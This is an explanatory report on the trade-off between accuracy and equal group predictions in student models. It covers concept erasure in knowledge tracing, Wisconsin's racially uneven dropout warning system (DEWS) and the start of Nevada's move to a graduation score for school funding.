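If a program has to guess from past answers alone whether a pupil is poor, its best clue is a low score, because poorer pupils get more exercises wrong on average. A low score is also the best clue that the pupil's next answer will be wrong, so the estimated chances of being poor and of answering wrongly mostly rise and fall together.

Hounzinhin and colleagues used Eedi data to measure how much information about family income overlaps with information about what a pupil knows. They fitted two linear formulas to the same information about past results. One predicted a pupil's recent share of correct answers one step ahead, and the other predicted whether the pupil had the free-school-meals flag. The second formula explained only 1.7% of the variation in the flag, but its output had a correlation of 0.97, ignoring the sign, with the first formula's predictions.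 Past results therefore contained little information about family income, and nearly all of it was also information about what the pupil knew.

Concept erasure is a family of methods that remove a signal like this from the numbers inside a model. A knowledge tracing network stores a pupil's history as a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. If the average point for poorer pupils differs from the average for others, concept erasure flattens the space along the direction of that difference until the two averages coincide. LEACE, published in 2023, does this with the smallest possible change to the points. Afterwards, any linear prediction from the points has the same average for both groups.

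Removing a group gap from a model's predictions can make them less accurate, because the gap in pupils' actual results remains. By the 25th answer, flagged pupils on Eedi had recent results 8.5 points lower than other pupils. A model of how results change from one answer to the next predicted a gap of 8.0 points. After the researchers removed four directions linked to the flag, the model predicted almost no gap, but its mean squared error rose from 0.008 to 0.070. Removing four random directions raised the error only to 0.027, while removing the single LEACE direction raised it to 0.068, so most of the increase came from losing the group signal. The comparison exaggerates the harm to a tutor, because recent results change slowly, which made the original model's task easy.

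The same thing happened with the Open University data. Students from the most deprived areas had average marks 4.8 points lower. The original model predicted a gap of 4.7 points, and the erased model predicted almost no gap.

### The smallest possible cost

In the formula for the minimum cost, p1 and p0 are the shares of students in the poorer group and the other group. Δ is the gap between the two groups' average predictions in the best possible model. R² is the share of the variation in group membership that the model's information explains. It is 0 if the information explains nothing and 1 if it identifies exactly which students are in the poorer group.

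The best possible model predicts each student's true chance of success, given the data it has about them. If a developer changes each prediction by an amount d, the mean squared error rises by the average of d², because the best model's errors are unrelated to anything in that data.

To close the gap, the average change among poorer students must be higher than the average change among the others by Δ. But the model doesn't see who is poor. It can only work out q, the probability that a student is poor, from the information it has. For any change that depends only on that information, the difference between the groups' average changes is the covariance of d and q divided by p0 × p1. The change therefore has to satisfy:

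covariance of d and q = p0 × p1 × Δ

Covariance measures how far two quantities move together, and its square can't exceed the product of their variances. This puts a lower limit on the size of the change:

variance of d ≥ (p0 × p1 × Δ)² / variance of q

If 1 stands for a poor student and 0 for any other, group membership has a variance of p0 × p1, so q has a variance of R² × p0 × p1. Putting that into the inequality gives:

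minimum extra squared error = p0 × p1 × Δ² / R²

A developer reaches the minimum by changing each prediction in proportion to q. Earlier work on regression with equal group averages had a similar structure, and the researchers mainly add a way to use it as an audit.

Suppose 75% of students are better off, 25% are poorer, and the gap between the two groups' average predictions is 0.07. If the model's inputs predict who is poor with an R² of 0.05, removing the gap raises the mean squared error by at least 0.75 × 0.25 × 0.07² / 0.05 = 0.018. With an R² of 0.20, the minimum increase is 0.005. If the model could see who was poor, R² would be 1 and the minimum increase would be 0.0009.

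Removing the same gap requires larger changes to predictions when the group signal is weaker, and more of the change goes to the wrong students. A model that sees the flag can raise each poorer student's prediction by 5.25 points and lower everyone else's by 1.75. A model without the flag has to rely on q, the estimated probability that a student is poorer. With an R² of 0.20, q averages 40% among poorer students and 20% among the others, and the model has to use that 20-point difference to produce a 7-point shift. With an R² of 0.05, the averages are 29% and 24%, so it has to produce the same shift from a 5-point difference. A typical prediction then moves by about 14 points instead of 7, and if the changes follow a bell curve, about a third of the poorer students get lower predictions than before.

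Removing a weak signal doesn't by itself reduce accuracy much. In the researchers' simulated data with an R² of 0.01, removal didn't reduce accuracy when the group was unrelated to the outcome. When the same signal marked the group and predicted the outcome, removal destroyed almost all of the model's predictive power. The loss can't exceed all of that power, because giving every student the same prediction also closes the gap.

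In the Open University data, the predicted gap was 2.4 points between women and men and 2.9 points between disabled and other students. The records explained 6% of the variation in gender but only 0.4% of the variation in disability. Removing the disability gap increased the squared error by 0.0185, eight times as much as removing the gender gap did.

The loss of accuracy also rises with the square of the gap removed, so closing half the gap reduces accuracy by a quarter as much as closing all of it.

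### Forecasting the cost

The audit has three stages, each using a different set of classes. On the first set, the analyst fits the tutor's model and a second model that uses the same information to estimate each pupil's chance of being poor. On the second set, the analyst uses these estimates to correct the tutor's predictions until the average gap closes, and forecasts how much accuracy the correction will lose. The analyst gives no forecast, which the researchers call abstaining, if the data can't rule out a gap of zero, if the second model can't detect the group, or if the estimated loss varies too much across resampled data. On the third set, the analyst applies the correction and measures the actual loss of accuracy and the remaining gap.

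Loss of accuracy here means an increase in Brier score, the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the result (1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one). A model that always predicts 50% scores 0.25.

Hounzinhin and colleagues ran the audit on Eedi with five different divisions of the classes. The forecast cost was between 0.018 and 0.023, and the measured cost was between 0.017 and 0.027, averaging 0.021. The measured cost fell inside the forecast's 95% interval all five times. This is limited support for the forecast, because the intervals were one to two times as wide as the forecast and the five divisions reused the same classes. The correction closed at least 80% of the gap in four divisions. In the other, it overshot and left a gap in the opposite direction, a fifth as large as the original.

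On ASSISTments, an American tutoring platform, the audit abstained all five times. The data don't include family income, so the researchers compared schools with higher and lower results. The model meant to detect the group failed at schools outside its training data. Applying the correction anyway made predictions much worse in one division, raising the Brier score by 0.26, or by 0.16 after the researchers limited predictions to the range from 0 to 1.

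The audit was not run on the Open University data, which record marks for whole assessments rather than answers to single questions. Those data were used only to check the formula. For students from deprived areas, the formula gave a cost of 0.0245, and the measured cost on new students was 0.0246.

The network in the Eedi audit was DKT. Without ever seeing the flag, it predicted a gap of 4.8 points between flagged and other pupils, when the real gap was 8.2. The researchers compared four ways of removing the predicted gap:

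| Change to DKT on Eedi | Predicted gap remaining | Change in AUC | Extra Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erase the flag from the summary of past answers | 61% | −0.026 | 0.008 |
| Erase it separately for each skill | 43% | −0.034 | 0.010 |
| Retrain with a penalty on the gap | 3% | −0.096 | 0.022 |
| Correct the final predictions | 3% | −0.077 | 0.021 |

Erasing the flag from the summary left most of the gap because the network also uses the skill that the next question tests, and flagged pupils tend to be tested on different skills from other pupils. The erasure did little harm to the predictions mainly because it removed so little of the gap.

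Closing the gap raised the Brier score by 0.021, about two-thirds of the difference between DKT and a model that was barely better than guessing. That model, one of the erased ones, had an AUC of 0.52 and a Brier score 0.032 worse than DKT's.

Removing the gap lowers AUC more in better models. When DKT could use 100 past answers instead of 25, its AUC rose from 0.711 to 0.746 and it predicted more of the real gap. The AUC lost to the correction also rose, from 0.031 to about 0.035.

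### What a tutor does with equal predictions

Suppose a quarter of the pupils in a class are poorer, and they answer 53% of questions correctly while the others answer 60%. If the tutor's average prediction has to be the same for both groups, it will be about 58%. That overrates poorer pupils by 5 points on average and underrates the others by 2. PSCRF similarly overrated poor Australian students.

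If a tutor offers a hint when predicted success is below 55%, adding 5 points to poorer pupils' predictions means a typical poorer pupil no longer gets one. If the tutor chooses exercises with a predicted 70% chance of success, the poorer pupil gets exercises with a real chance of about 65%. If it ends practice on a skill at 95% estimated mastery, it ends practice too early for pupils whose real figure is 90%, one in ten of whom hasn't learned the skill.

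Doroudi and Brunskill (2019), in *Fairer but Not Fair Enough*, show how a tutor can stop practice too early for one group. They simulated slow learners, who had a 5% chance of learning a skill from each exercise, and fast learners, who had a 30% chance. They suggest that slow learners could represent students who have had worse teaching. A single Bayesian knowledge tracing model, fitted to a mixture of both groups, estimated the chance of learning at about 10%. Practice stopped when the model estimated a 95% probability that the student had the skill. Under this model, 5.5% of slow learners stopped without the skill, compared with 0.3% of fast learners. A simpler rule, which stops practice after three correct answers in a row, raised these figures to 10.3% and 0.9%.

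This unfairness arose because the model was wrong about both groups. When Doroudi and Brunskill gave each group its own accurate model, the figures were 3.0% and 2.0%, and the remaining difference had no consistent direction across learning rates. Separate models didn't help when students learned gradually but the model assumed they learned all at once. In that case, when the tutor declared mastery, slow learners had a 45% chance of getting the next question right and fast learners had a 56% chance. A model that assumed gradual learning and adjusted to each student brought both groups to about 96%.

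Hounzinhin and colleagues tried something close to the mixed model on Eedi. They kept each pupil's current results but removed the flag's effect on how those results would change. Accuracy one step ahead barely fell. But when the model forecast from the start of a 25-answer window, it predicted a gap of 0.7 points, while the real gap grew to 8.5.

A model can predict equally well for two groups and still lead a tutor to teach them unequally. Tschiatschek, Knobelsdorf and Singla (2022), in *Equity and Fairness of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing*, simulated two groups of students, one of which learned more slowly and guessed correctly more often. A single model had an AUC of 0.67 for both groups, but a tutor that used it taught the slower group 29% of the skills and the faster group 75%. When the tutor used the correct model for each group, both learned 96%, though the slower group needed 308 exercises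 and the faster one 105.

Tschiatschek and colleagues propose a model that estimates each student's learning speed from their answers as they go. When a tutor used it to teach 20 skills to the kinds of learner that Doroudi and Brunskill had simulated, both groups learned about 97% of the skills. Fast learners needed 120 exercises, compared with 170 under the mixed model. The tutor doesn't need any information about a student's family.

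Raising the mastery threshold for everyone is a cruder fix. When Tschiatschek and colleagues gave slow learners a model built for fast ones, they had to raise the threshold from 95% to 99.8% for the slow learners to master 95% of the skills. At that threshold, fast learners did about 45% more exercises. A stricter threshold can also mislead evaluators. *One Mastery Threshold Does Not Fit All Knowledge Tracing Models* (2026) points out that students who pass it may do better afterwards only because fewer and stronger students get through.

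### Closing a gap by making someone worse off

Levelling down means closing a gap by making the better-off group worse off, without helping anyone else. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that many fairness methods do this because they measure only the difference between groups, which a developer can shrink by helping the worse-off group or by harming the better-off one. The adversarial training that cut AKT's gender gap on the Open University data levelled down, because it made the model worse for everyone.

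Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend setting a minimum standard for every group instead of requiring equal performance. Suppose a tutor correctly predicts 85% of richer pupils' correct answers and 70% of poorer pupils'. A developer could equalise these at 77%, which would make the tutor worse for richer pupils. A minimum of 80% would require an improvement for poorer pupils only. That improvement might still make other predictions worse, for instance if the tutor also predicted success for more of the poorer pupils' wrong answers.

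Hounzinhin and colleagues tested floors in a tutoring simulator with 150 students in two equal groups, over 25 turns. Each student had a knowledge level between 0 and 1, and one group lost a little knowledge every turn. The program that assigned help planned three turns ahead to raise knowledge and reduce an artificial "disparity" score, which drifted down for the disadvantaged group and rose with help.

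Erasing the group signal from the program's model lowered the disadvantaged group's final knowledge from 0.94 to 0.53 and raised the other group's from 0.65 to 0.96. With the original model, the disadvantaged group did better because the program sent it extra help. The total amount of help was about the same after erasure. In all 24 settings where group mattered, erasure lowered the final knowledge of one group.

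Forcing the predicted disparity gap to zero narrowed the disparity gap in all 24 settings but lowered one group's knowledge in 23 of them. In the main setting, the better-off group's knowledge fell by 0.56, and the gap in knowledge grew from 0.19 to 0.98.

The program's goal mattered more than the erasure did. When the program was set only to maximize average knowledge, erasure did not lower that average for the same amount of help. But the disadvantaged group finished 0.51 behind, even when the program used the simulator's true equations, because each unit of help produced more knowledge in the other group.

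The researchers then had the program target the knowledge gap. In this test the group without the disadvantage was behind, because the starting program was already giving the other group extra help.

| Program | Group behind | Group ahead | Total help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | 0.57 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Close the knowledge gap, no floors | 0.66 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Close the knowledge gap, with floors | 0.76 | 0.80 | 1.14 |
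| Extra help for the group behind | 0.75 | 0.79 | 1.14 |

Without floors, one group gained 0.09 and the other lost 0.09. Hounzinhin and colleagues count this as levelling down because one group's average fell. Mittelstadt and colleagues are concerned with losses that don't help anyone, but here one group's loss made the other's gain possible. A school with a fixed number of tutoring hours might reasonably make that trade.

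With floors protecting each group's average, both groups gained, but only because the program gave 14% more help. Simply giving more help to the group that was behind did about as well. The researchers proved that over a single turn, if help works equally well for both groups, no program can narrow the predicted gap without either extra help or a loss for one group. They built the simulator themselves, and because the floors apply only to group averages, an individual student can still lose.

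They recommend keeping the predictions accurate and applying any fairness requirement to the decision about who gets help. To guarantee each income group a minimum of help, a tutor would need to know each pupil's family income, which Eedi lacks for most pupils. Giving extra help to any pupil who is behind doesn't require income data, and poorer pupils would get more of that help as long as they are behind more often.

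### When equal predictions are the right goal

People argue for equal predictions across groups because past results reflect past injustice. Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, distinguish between the potential people are born with, the abilities they develop, and the abilities a test measures. Unequal schools can create a gap between groups in developed ability, and bad questions can create one in test results. They give counterexamples to the rule that predictions should be equal if the groups have the same potential and either bad measurement or unjust circumstances caused the gap. Showing that a gap is unjust therefore doesn't settle whether to remove it from the predictions.

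People also disagree about which circumstances are unjust. Hertweck and colleagues discuss parents who raise their children's test scores by reading them bedtime stories. On some theories of justice this is fair, and on others it isn't, because the children did nothing to earn the advantage. The same disagreement applies to books at home, which Zhang and colleagues allowed to influence a student's estimate.

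The case for equal predictions is clearest when a question measures knowledge badly, as the ski-pass question does. The audit would still report a loss of accuracy for that question, because it compares predictions with recorded answers, and poorer pupils would still get it wrong more often. The audit's figure of 0.021 measures harm to students only as far as the recorded answers reflect what they know.

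When unequal teaching caused the gap, the case for removing it from the predictions depends on how doing so would affect pupils. *Equalizing Financial Impact in Supervised Learning* (2018) suggests that statistical parity may be closer to fair when historical mistreatment explains the groups' different base rates, but warns against imposing it without knowing why they differ. *A Systematic Approach to Group Fairness in Automated Decision Making* (2021) reports the argument that past injustice alone doesn't justify parity, because equal predictions can hurt the group they are meant to help. For example, a tutor with equalized predictions could stop a poorer pupil's practice too early.

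Labels affect teachers' expectations, which is another reason to want equal predictions. But equalizing group averages only changes which pupils get low scores. If the group signal is weak, some poor pupils who had higher scores before will now get low ones. A school that worries about labels could let the tutor use accurate predictions to choose exercises without showing them to teachers.

Equal predictions make more sense when a score determines who gets an opportunity, such as a place in an advanced class, and the teaching there would build the skill applicants lack. Poorer students who get in because of a higher estimate would receive more teaching, whereas in a tutor a higher estimate gives them less practice.

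## Wisconsin's dropout warnings

From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) estimated middle-school students' chances of graduating from high school on time, using inputs that included race and family income. Schools were supposed to respond to a low prediction with counselling or extra teaching. In 2023 The Markup, an American news site that investigates technology, reported that DEWS raised false alarms far more often about Black and Hispanic students than about White ones. The same year, university researchers found that its scores were more accurate for non-White students, and that a school following its ranking would help White students first. Both findings can be true, but they call for different corrections.

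### How the state scored its students

About 90% of Wisconsin's students graduate on time, but the rate differs by race. In 2022 it was 94% for White students, 82% for Hispanic students and 71% for Black students, according to The Markup's *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023). In 2011 the state's Department of Public Instruction (DPI) asked for $20 million to send to struggling districts. The governor, Scott Walker, instead cut state funding for schools by nearly $800 million over two years. DPI looked for a cheaper way to close the gaps and began piloting the Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) in 2012.

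About 6,000 students dropped out each year, most of them in the last two years of high school. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS)* explains that the department chose to score younger students because the warning signs typically appear in the middle grades.

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023; published as a conference paper in 2025) gives the most detailed account of DEWS. The model used more than 40 facts about each student. Some described the student's record, such as attendance, state test scores, suspensions and changes of school. Others were the student's race, sex, disability, knowledge of English and eligibility for free or reduced-price lunch, a sign of low family income. The rest described the student's year group and covered race and income again, through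 the share of students who were non-White and the share who qualified for the lunches.

DPI trained a new model for each grade every year, using the five most recent year groups whose graduation results it knew. It trained the 2020–21 model for eighth-graders on students who had been in eighth grade from 2011–12 to 2015–16. If a school had become much better at keeping Black students enrolled since then, the model's predictions would not yet reflect the improvement.

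The result was a score from 0 to 100, with a margin of error of about 3 points for most students. DPI labelled a student high risk if the score plus the margin was below 78.5, and low risk if the score minus the margin was above it. Everyone else was moderate risk. Twice a year, schools received a list of students marked red, yellow or green. By early 2015 DEWS covered 225,000 students in about 1,000 schools, according to REL Midwest's *Making Connections The State Role in EWS* (2015).

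### Most students marked red graduated

Perdomo and colleagues checked the scores of about 215,000 eighth-graders against what happened to them later. Nearly 97% of the low-risk students graduated on time, as did 83% of the moderate-risk students and just under 70% of the high-risk students. For a typical 1,000 students, that works out roughly as follows:

| Label | Students | Graduated on time | Did not |
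|---|---|---|---|
| High risk (red) | 110 | 77 | 33 |
| Moderate risk (yellow) | 60 | 50 | 10 |
| Low risk (green) | 830 | 805 | 25 |

The Markup reported that DEWS was wrong nearly three-quarters of the time when it predicted that a student wouldn't graduate. That is close to the figure in the first row, but calling all of these predictions wrong is harsh. DPI put students in red if their predicted chance of graduating was below about 75%, so red included many students whom the model expected to graduate. If every student in a group has a 70% chance of graduating, and the model predicts exactly that, about 70% of the group will still graduate.

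The figure is stronger evidence of a problem with the label than with the model. A teacher who sees "high risk" in red next to a name probably doesn't imagine a child who has a 70% chance of graduating.

Todd Feathers, who led The Markup's investigation, told PBS Wisconsin that DPI knowingly accepted these false alarms in order to catch the students who would drop out. But only 33 of the 68 students in the table who didn't graduate had a red label, and 25 had a green one.

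The model ranked students fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80, somewhat below the 0.86 that DPI's early work had estimated. But its scores were too low for everyone. On the web page for its *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, DPI told schools that a student with a score of 60 resembled earlier students, 60% of whom had graduated. Perdomo and colleagues found that around 80% of non-White students with a score of about 60 graduated, and that White students with that score graduated even more often.

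### What schools did with the list

DPI recommended that schools look at students labelled red first, but didn't require it. Perdomo and colleagues report that counsellors mostly used the list to decide which new ninth-graders to see first. Between 2018 and 2021, around two-thirds of districts logged on at least once a year, and larger districts did so more often. Teachers in small rural districts already know their students, so they have less use for a score.

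Districts that look at the list don't necessarily act on it. In an informal survey by The Markup, 80 of more than 400 districts replied, and 38% of those said they used DEWS. Sara Croney, the superintendent of one district, said of the state, "They just handed us the data and said, 'Figure it out.'" Staff in another district, Cudahy, told The Markup that they hadn't known about the predictions and that their counsellors were excited to have them. After reading The Markup's findings, Cudahy's superintendent wrote that they had changed her view.

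DPI's guide for schools didn't mention that race, sex and lunch status were important inputs. DPI's web page referred to "a combination of student demographic attributes" but didn't list them.

Middle schools in Racine once used DEWS to choose students for a "Violence Free Zone" programme, so the label didn't always lead to tutoring. The programme included sending disruptive students to a separate classroom, and a student flagged by mistake could miss ordinary lessons.

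Students had the least information. Feathers said that none of those he interviewed had known DEWS existed. In The Markup's *We're Not Living a Predicted Life* (2023), two Black students from Cudahy High School, Mia Townsend and Maurice Newton, say they were shocked that the state used race to predict whether they would graduate. Newton thought the words "high risk" would discourage struggling students. Townsend said the state should use its data to improve schools like the ones she had attended on the north side of Milwaukee, which is close to what Perdomo and colleagues propose.

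### Where the 42 and 18 points come from

The best-known figures about DEWS are that its false alarm rate was 42 percentage points higher for Black students than for White students, and 18 points higher for Hispanic students. Privacy International's *Wisconsin schools use early warning system to identify potential dropouts* credits these figures to the Berkeley study by Perdomo and colleagues. But The Markup credits them to DPI, which analysed the fairness of DEWS in 2021 and summarised the results in an internal presentation.

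The Markup's account is more believable because it did the original reporting, which Privacy International was summarising. In October 2021, Feathers filed a public records request, *Agency predictive model documentation (Department of Public Instruction)*, asking DPI for its validation studies, and DPI sent him files on DEWS. Perdomo and colleagues compare White students with all other students, so separate figures for Black and Hispanic students are unlikely to be theirs.

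A "false alarm rate" can mean the share of red-labelled students who graduate, or the share of graduates who had a red label. The first meaning can't be right here. Black students in general had a graduation rate of 71%, and those with a red label would hardly graduate more often. If red-labelled Black students had a rate 42 points above that of red-labelled White students, the White rate would be 29% at most, and the rate for all red-labelled students couldn't come near the 70% that Perdomo and colleagues found.

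So the figures must describe graduates. If, say, 4% of the White students who graduated on time had been marked red a few years earlier, 46% of the Black students who graduated on time would have been.

### White students first

Perdomo and colleagues compared scores with graduation rates in each group and found that the scores were closer to the actual rates for non-White students, students from low-income families and students with disabilities. Research on other prediction systems has often found the reverse.

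The scores were too low for everyone, but especially for White students. Among students whose actual chance of graduating was 80%, White students scored about 35 and non-White students about 60. A counsellor who had time for only some of the red-labelled students and started with the lowest scores would see White students before non-White students who were equally likely to drop out. Non-White students were therefore at a disadvantage because their scores were more accurate. In the same way, better-off students would come before poorer ones, and students without disabilities before those with them.

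The researchers call the low scores "benign" because students with higher scores did graduate more often. That is true within each group, but a non-White student with a score of 60 is more likely to drop out than a White student with a score of 50.

Nobody knows how often schools worked down the list in this way. A school that went only by the colours would have treated the two students the same, since scores of 35 and 60 are both red.

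### How both findings can be true

In this invented example, a state has 1,000 White and 1,000 non-White students. The model gives each student one of three scores, and the first two are red. The graduation rates follow the pattern that Perdomo and colleagues found.

| Score | White students | White graduates | Non-White students | Non-White graduates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35 (red) | 10 | 8 (80%) | 100 | 60 (60%) |
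| 60 (red) | 30 | 27 (90%) | 170 | 136 (80%) |
| 90 (green) | 960 | 912 (95%) | 730 | 657 (90%) |

At every score, White students graduate more often, so the model gives them lower scores than non-White students with the same real chance of graduating. But far more non-White students have low scores. Among students who graduate, 196 of 853 non-White students (23%) had a red label, compared with 35 of 947 White students (4%). The Markup's complaint and the researchers' complaint are both true of this table.

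As on Eedi, most of the difference in false alarms comes from the groups' different base rates, which partly reflect unequal schooling. The White students' low scores are an error, because nothing about their schooling explains why a score of 35 should mean an 80% chance for them and a 60% chance for another student.

Correcting the error would widen the false alarm gap. Suppose DPI fixed the scores and then marked red every student whose real chance of graduating was 80% or less. The 30 White students with a 90% chance would turn green, and no non-White student would change colour. The share of White graduates labelled red would fall from 4% to 1%, while the share for non-White graduates would stay at 23%.

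Wisconsin let each district decide how to respond to a red label. Ranking students in the wrong order matters more if the district gives red-labeled students a tutor, while false alarms matter more if it puts them in a separate classroom.

DPI defended the predictions by saying they reflected a real injustice. Its spokesperson, Abigail Swetz, told The Markup that the data analysis wasn't racist, and called it "math that reflects our systems". That is a fair answer about the gap in graduation rates, but it doesn't explain why the scores were wrong by different amounts for different groups.

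### Did a red label help anyone?

DPI wanted its dropout predictions to turn out wrong. If a red label led to help and the help worked, more of the students labelled red would graduate than would have without it.

Perdomo and colleagues tested this with a regression discontinuity, a method that compares people just on either side of a cutoff. A student with a score of 75.4 would typically be labeled red and one with 75.6 yellow, although there's almost no difference between them. If students just on the red side are more likely to graduate, the label is probably the reason. The study used 1,888 students within one point of the cutoff, all from districts that had logged on to see the scores.

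The red label raised the chance of graduating by an estimated 4.8 percentage points (95% interval −2 to 11.6), and moving from green to yellow raised it by an estimated 2.2 (−2.7 to 7.1). With intervals this wide, the test could reliably detect only effects of about 10 percentage points or more, which would be very large for a coloured label. When the researchers included students up to two points from the cutoff, the estimate for the red label fell to 2.4 percentage points, and its interval still included zero.

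The Markup, using findings the researchers had shared before publication, reported that DEWS had no effect on graduation. But the paper concludes that DEWS may have raised graduation rates by a few points, though it can't rule out no effect at all. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025), a later paper whose many authors include Perdomo, describes the evidence as suggesting "weak or null effects".

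The same estimate suggests that the red label did not seriously hold back students near the cutoff, on average. Serious harm would have lowered their graduation rate, and the interval makes an average drop of more than 2 points unlikely. For non-White students alone, the interval runs from −7 to 10.7, so serious harm to them remains possible. The method also can't detect stigma that doesn't stop a student from graduating, or any effect on students far below the cutoff.

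A system that only lists at-risk students may have little effect. Perdomo and colleagues describe a federal trial in 73 schools in the Midwest, about half of which adopted an early warning system. After a year, those schools had slightly fewer students who were often absent, but suspensions and low grades hadn't changed. Liu and colleagues contrast DEWS with an advising programme at Georgia State University that used student data and gave students an adviser as well as a score. In a six-year randomised trial, that programme raised graduation by 7 points.

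### Scoring schools instead of students

A state may not need to score individual students to decide where help should go. Perdomo and colleagues trained one model on all the data DEWS used, plus census and school finance data, and a second only on facts about schools and districts, such as average test scores, spending per pupil and median household income. They then took the 11% of students each model scored lowest, the same share that DEWS marked red.

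Of the students the full model chose, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those chosen from school and district data alone. The researchers argue that this difference doesn't matter for a programme that raises each student's chance of graduating on time by 5 percentage points, because students in both groups have plenty of room to improve. Wisconsin has about 65,000 students in a grade, so a list of 11% of them would have roughly 7,000 students, and the programme would lead to about 350 more on-time graduates with either list.

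That assumes the help raises every student's chance of graduating by the same 5 points. If it instead got one in eight of the students who would otherwise not graduate through school, the full model's list would produce about 340 more graduates and the school list about 280. The researchers suggest that the school list might do better, because its students have better attendance and test scores and so may be closer to graduating and easier to help. No one has tested which is true.

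School data predict dropout this well because Wisconsin is so segregated. Five of its more than 500 high schools account for 10% of the state's dropouts. More than 90% of the students in those five schools qualify for free or reduced-price lunch, and over two-thirds are Black or Hispanic. The researchers warn that the result may not hold in a place like New York City.

A state that used only school data would overlook struggling students in good schools. About 10% of the students in the test were in this position. The school model didn't mark them as high risk, but the full model gave them less than a 90% chance of graduating. Perdomo and colleagues expect these students' schools to have more staff time for them. Money for smaller classes or better buildings, however, can only go to a school, and providing it doesn't require marking any child as high risk.

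The school model uses race and income to describe a place. Its inputs include the racial make-up and average income of a district, and every student there gets the same score.

### Why DEWS ended

The Markup published its investigation in April 2023. In September, García Mathewson reported in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, had used DEWS as an example of weak protection for students' civil rights. DPI told her that it had heard concerns for some time and was considering changes.

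The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction (DPI) withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023. In a letter to district administrators, it called this a pause "to explore possibilities for developing data tools" that would meet the needs of staff and students (DPI, 2023). At the same time, it stopped a related system that predicted readiness for college and careers. In the letter, DPI didn't say whether either system was accurate or fair, and it didn't mention race. The timing suggests that criticism influenced the decision, but DPI never said so.

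### Should race and income be inputs?

DPI isn't unusual in giving its model this information. In *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables* (2023), Ryan Baker, who co-wrote the reviews of algorithmic bias cited earlier, and three colleagues call the practice questionable, although they think most academic papers on dropout prediction favour it. Among commercial products for American schools, PowerSchool's risk model uses demographic data, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus leave it out.

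The usual argument for including race and income is that they make predictions more accurate. If two students have the same grades and attendance, but one faces discrimination or has to earn money for the family, their chances of graduating differ in ways the school's records don't show. Baker and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Kleinberg and others in which models predicted college grades substantially better with race than without it. Better prediction can also help disadvantaged students, because a school gets no warning about a student whose chances the model overrates.

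Other studies, including the two by Renzhe Yu's group described earlier and one by Deho and colleagues, found little or no gain. Baker and colleagues point out that Yu's models had far more other information than Kleinberg's, and Kelley's formula predicts a smaller gain in that case.

Removing race and income may also change little because proxies for them stay in the data. Wisconsin's model used the racial make-up and lunch eligibility of each student's year group, and Perdomo and colleagues found that among students in the same school environment, a student's own race was only weakly linked to graduation. They didn't test DEWS without race and lunch status, so it is unknown how many students' risk colour would have changed. A version without them would still have marked far more Black than White students red.

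Yu and colleagues argued for including such data even when it doesn't improve predictions. They said leaving it out is a "colorblind" choice that hides structural inequality, and in their data the inputs tended slightly to compensate disadvantaged groups. Baker and colleagues reply that including race can hide the inequality too. A principal who sees that race is one reason for a student's high risk may blame the family's culture and conclude that the school can't do anything about it.

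Their more practical objection is that staff can't act on these inputs the way they can act on absences. When absences and race are correlated, a model that uses both will split the predicted effect between them. Suppose a model without race takes 10 points off a student's score for missing a month of school, and one with race takes off 6 for the absences and 4 for being Black. If the school gets the student to attend every day, the first model restores all 10 points and the second only 6. Baker and colleagues call this "demographic destiny", because the second model keeps the 4-point deduction whatever the school does.

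They also worry about biased records. At a conference, researchers reported that a demographic variable improved their predictions of course grades, and when someone asked which one, they said it was race. Students from a historically disadvantaged group were getting lower course grades than other students with identical assignment marks and participation. Including race made the model more accurate because it had learned what was probably the instructors' own bias, so warning those instructors that the students were at risk would have done little to solve the problem. Graduating on time is a more objective measure than a course grade, but it depends on course grades, so the same bias can affect it.

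Removing race from DEWS would probably have eased one complaint and worsened the other. If race lowered Black students' scores, removing it would have raised them, and DEWS would have given fewer Black graduates a red label. But even with race as an input, non-White students scored higher than White students who were equally likely to drop out. Raising their scores would have moved them even further down a counsellor's list.

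Kristin Woelfel, a lawyer at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told García Mathewson that a government's use of race must be "narrowly tailored to achieve a compelling government interest". Preventing dropouts is surely such an interest, but using race for that purpose is hard to defend if the risk label may not have helped anyone. American courts don't apply this test to family income, so a state could lawfully keep lunch status and drop race. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union suggested using aggregate data wherever they are good enough, as Perdomo and colleagues found them to be in Wisconsin.

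Baker and colleagues recommend keeping demographic data out of predictive models and using it to check the predictions for each group. DPI ran such a check in 2021, and schools kept receiving the scores for about two more years.

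## Nevada's replacement of family income with a graduation score

Wisconsin let schools decide how to use its list of students who might not graduate, but Nevada uses a similar prediction to allocate school funding. Until 2023, Nevada's school districts received extra "at-risk" funding for students from low-income families. They now receive it for the students whom a company's model rates least likely to graduate on time, and about 200,000 fewer students count as at-risk.

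Most other American states define at-risk students mainly by family poverty, according to the Commission on School Funding (2025), which advises Nevada on its funding formula. *Understanding the At-Risk Indicator* (Tanner, Krausen and colleagues, 2025), an evaluation by the research organisation WestEd, reports that Nevada was the first state to use machine learning to identify these students.

### From school lunches to a score

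In 2019, Nevada's legislature adopted a school funding formula, the Pupil-Centered Funding Plan, that pays a base amount for every student and adds a percentage, called a weight, for students who need more. *NRS 387.1211* (Nevada Revised Statutes, 2022) defined an at-risk pupil as one who qualified for free or reduced-price lunch or who met another measure chosen by the State Board of Education.

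The Board commissioned a graduation score from Infinite Campus, the company whose software holds Nevada's student records. According to *A Quiet Regulatory Change Could Hurt Nevada's Most Vulnerable Students*, by the school-funding advocacy group Educate Nevada Now, officials presented the score as more inclusive than family income because turmoil at home or frequent moves can put a student at risk whatever the family earns.

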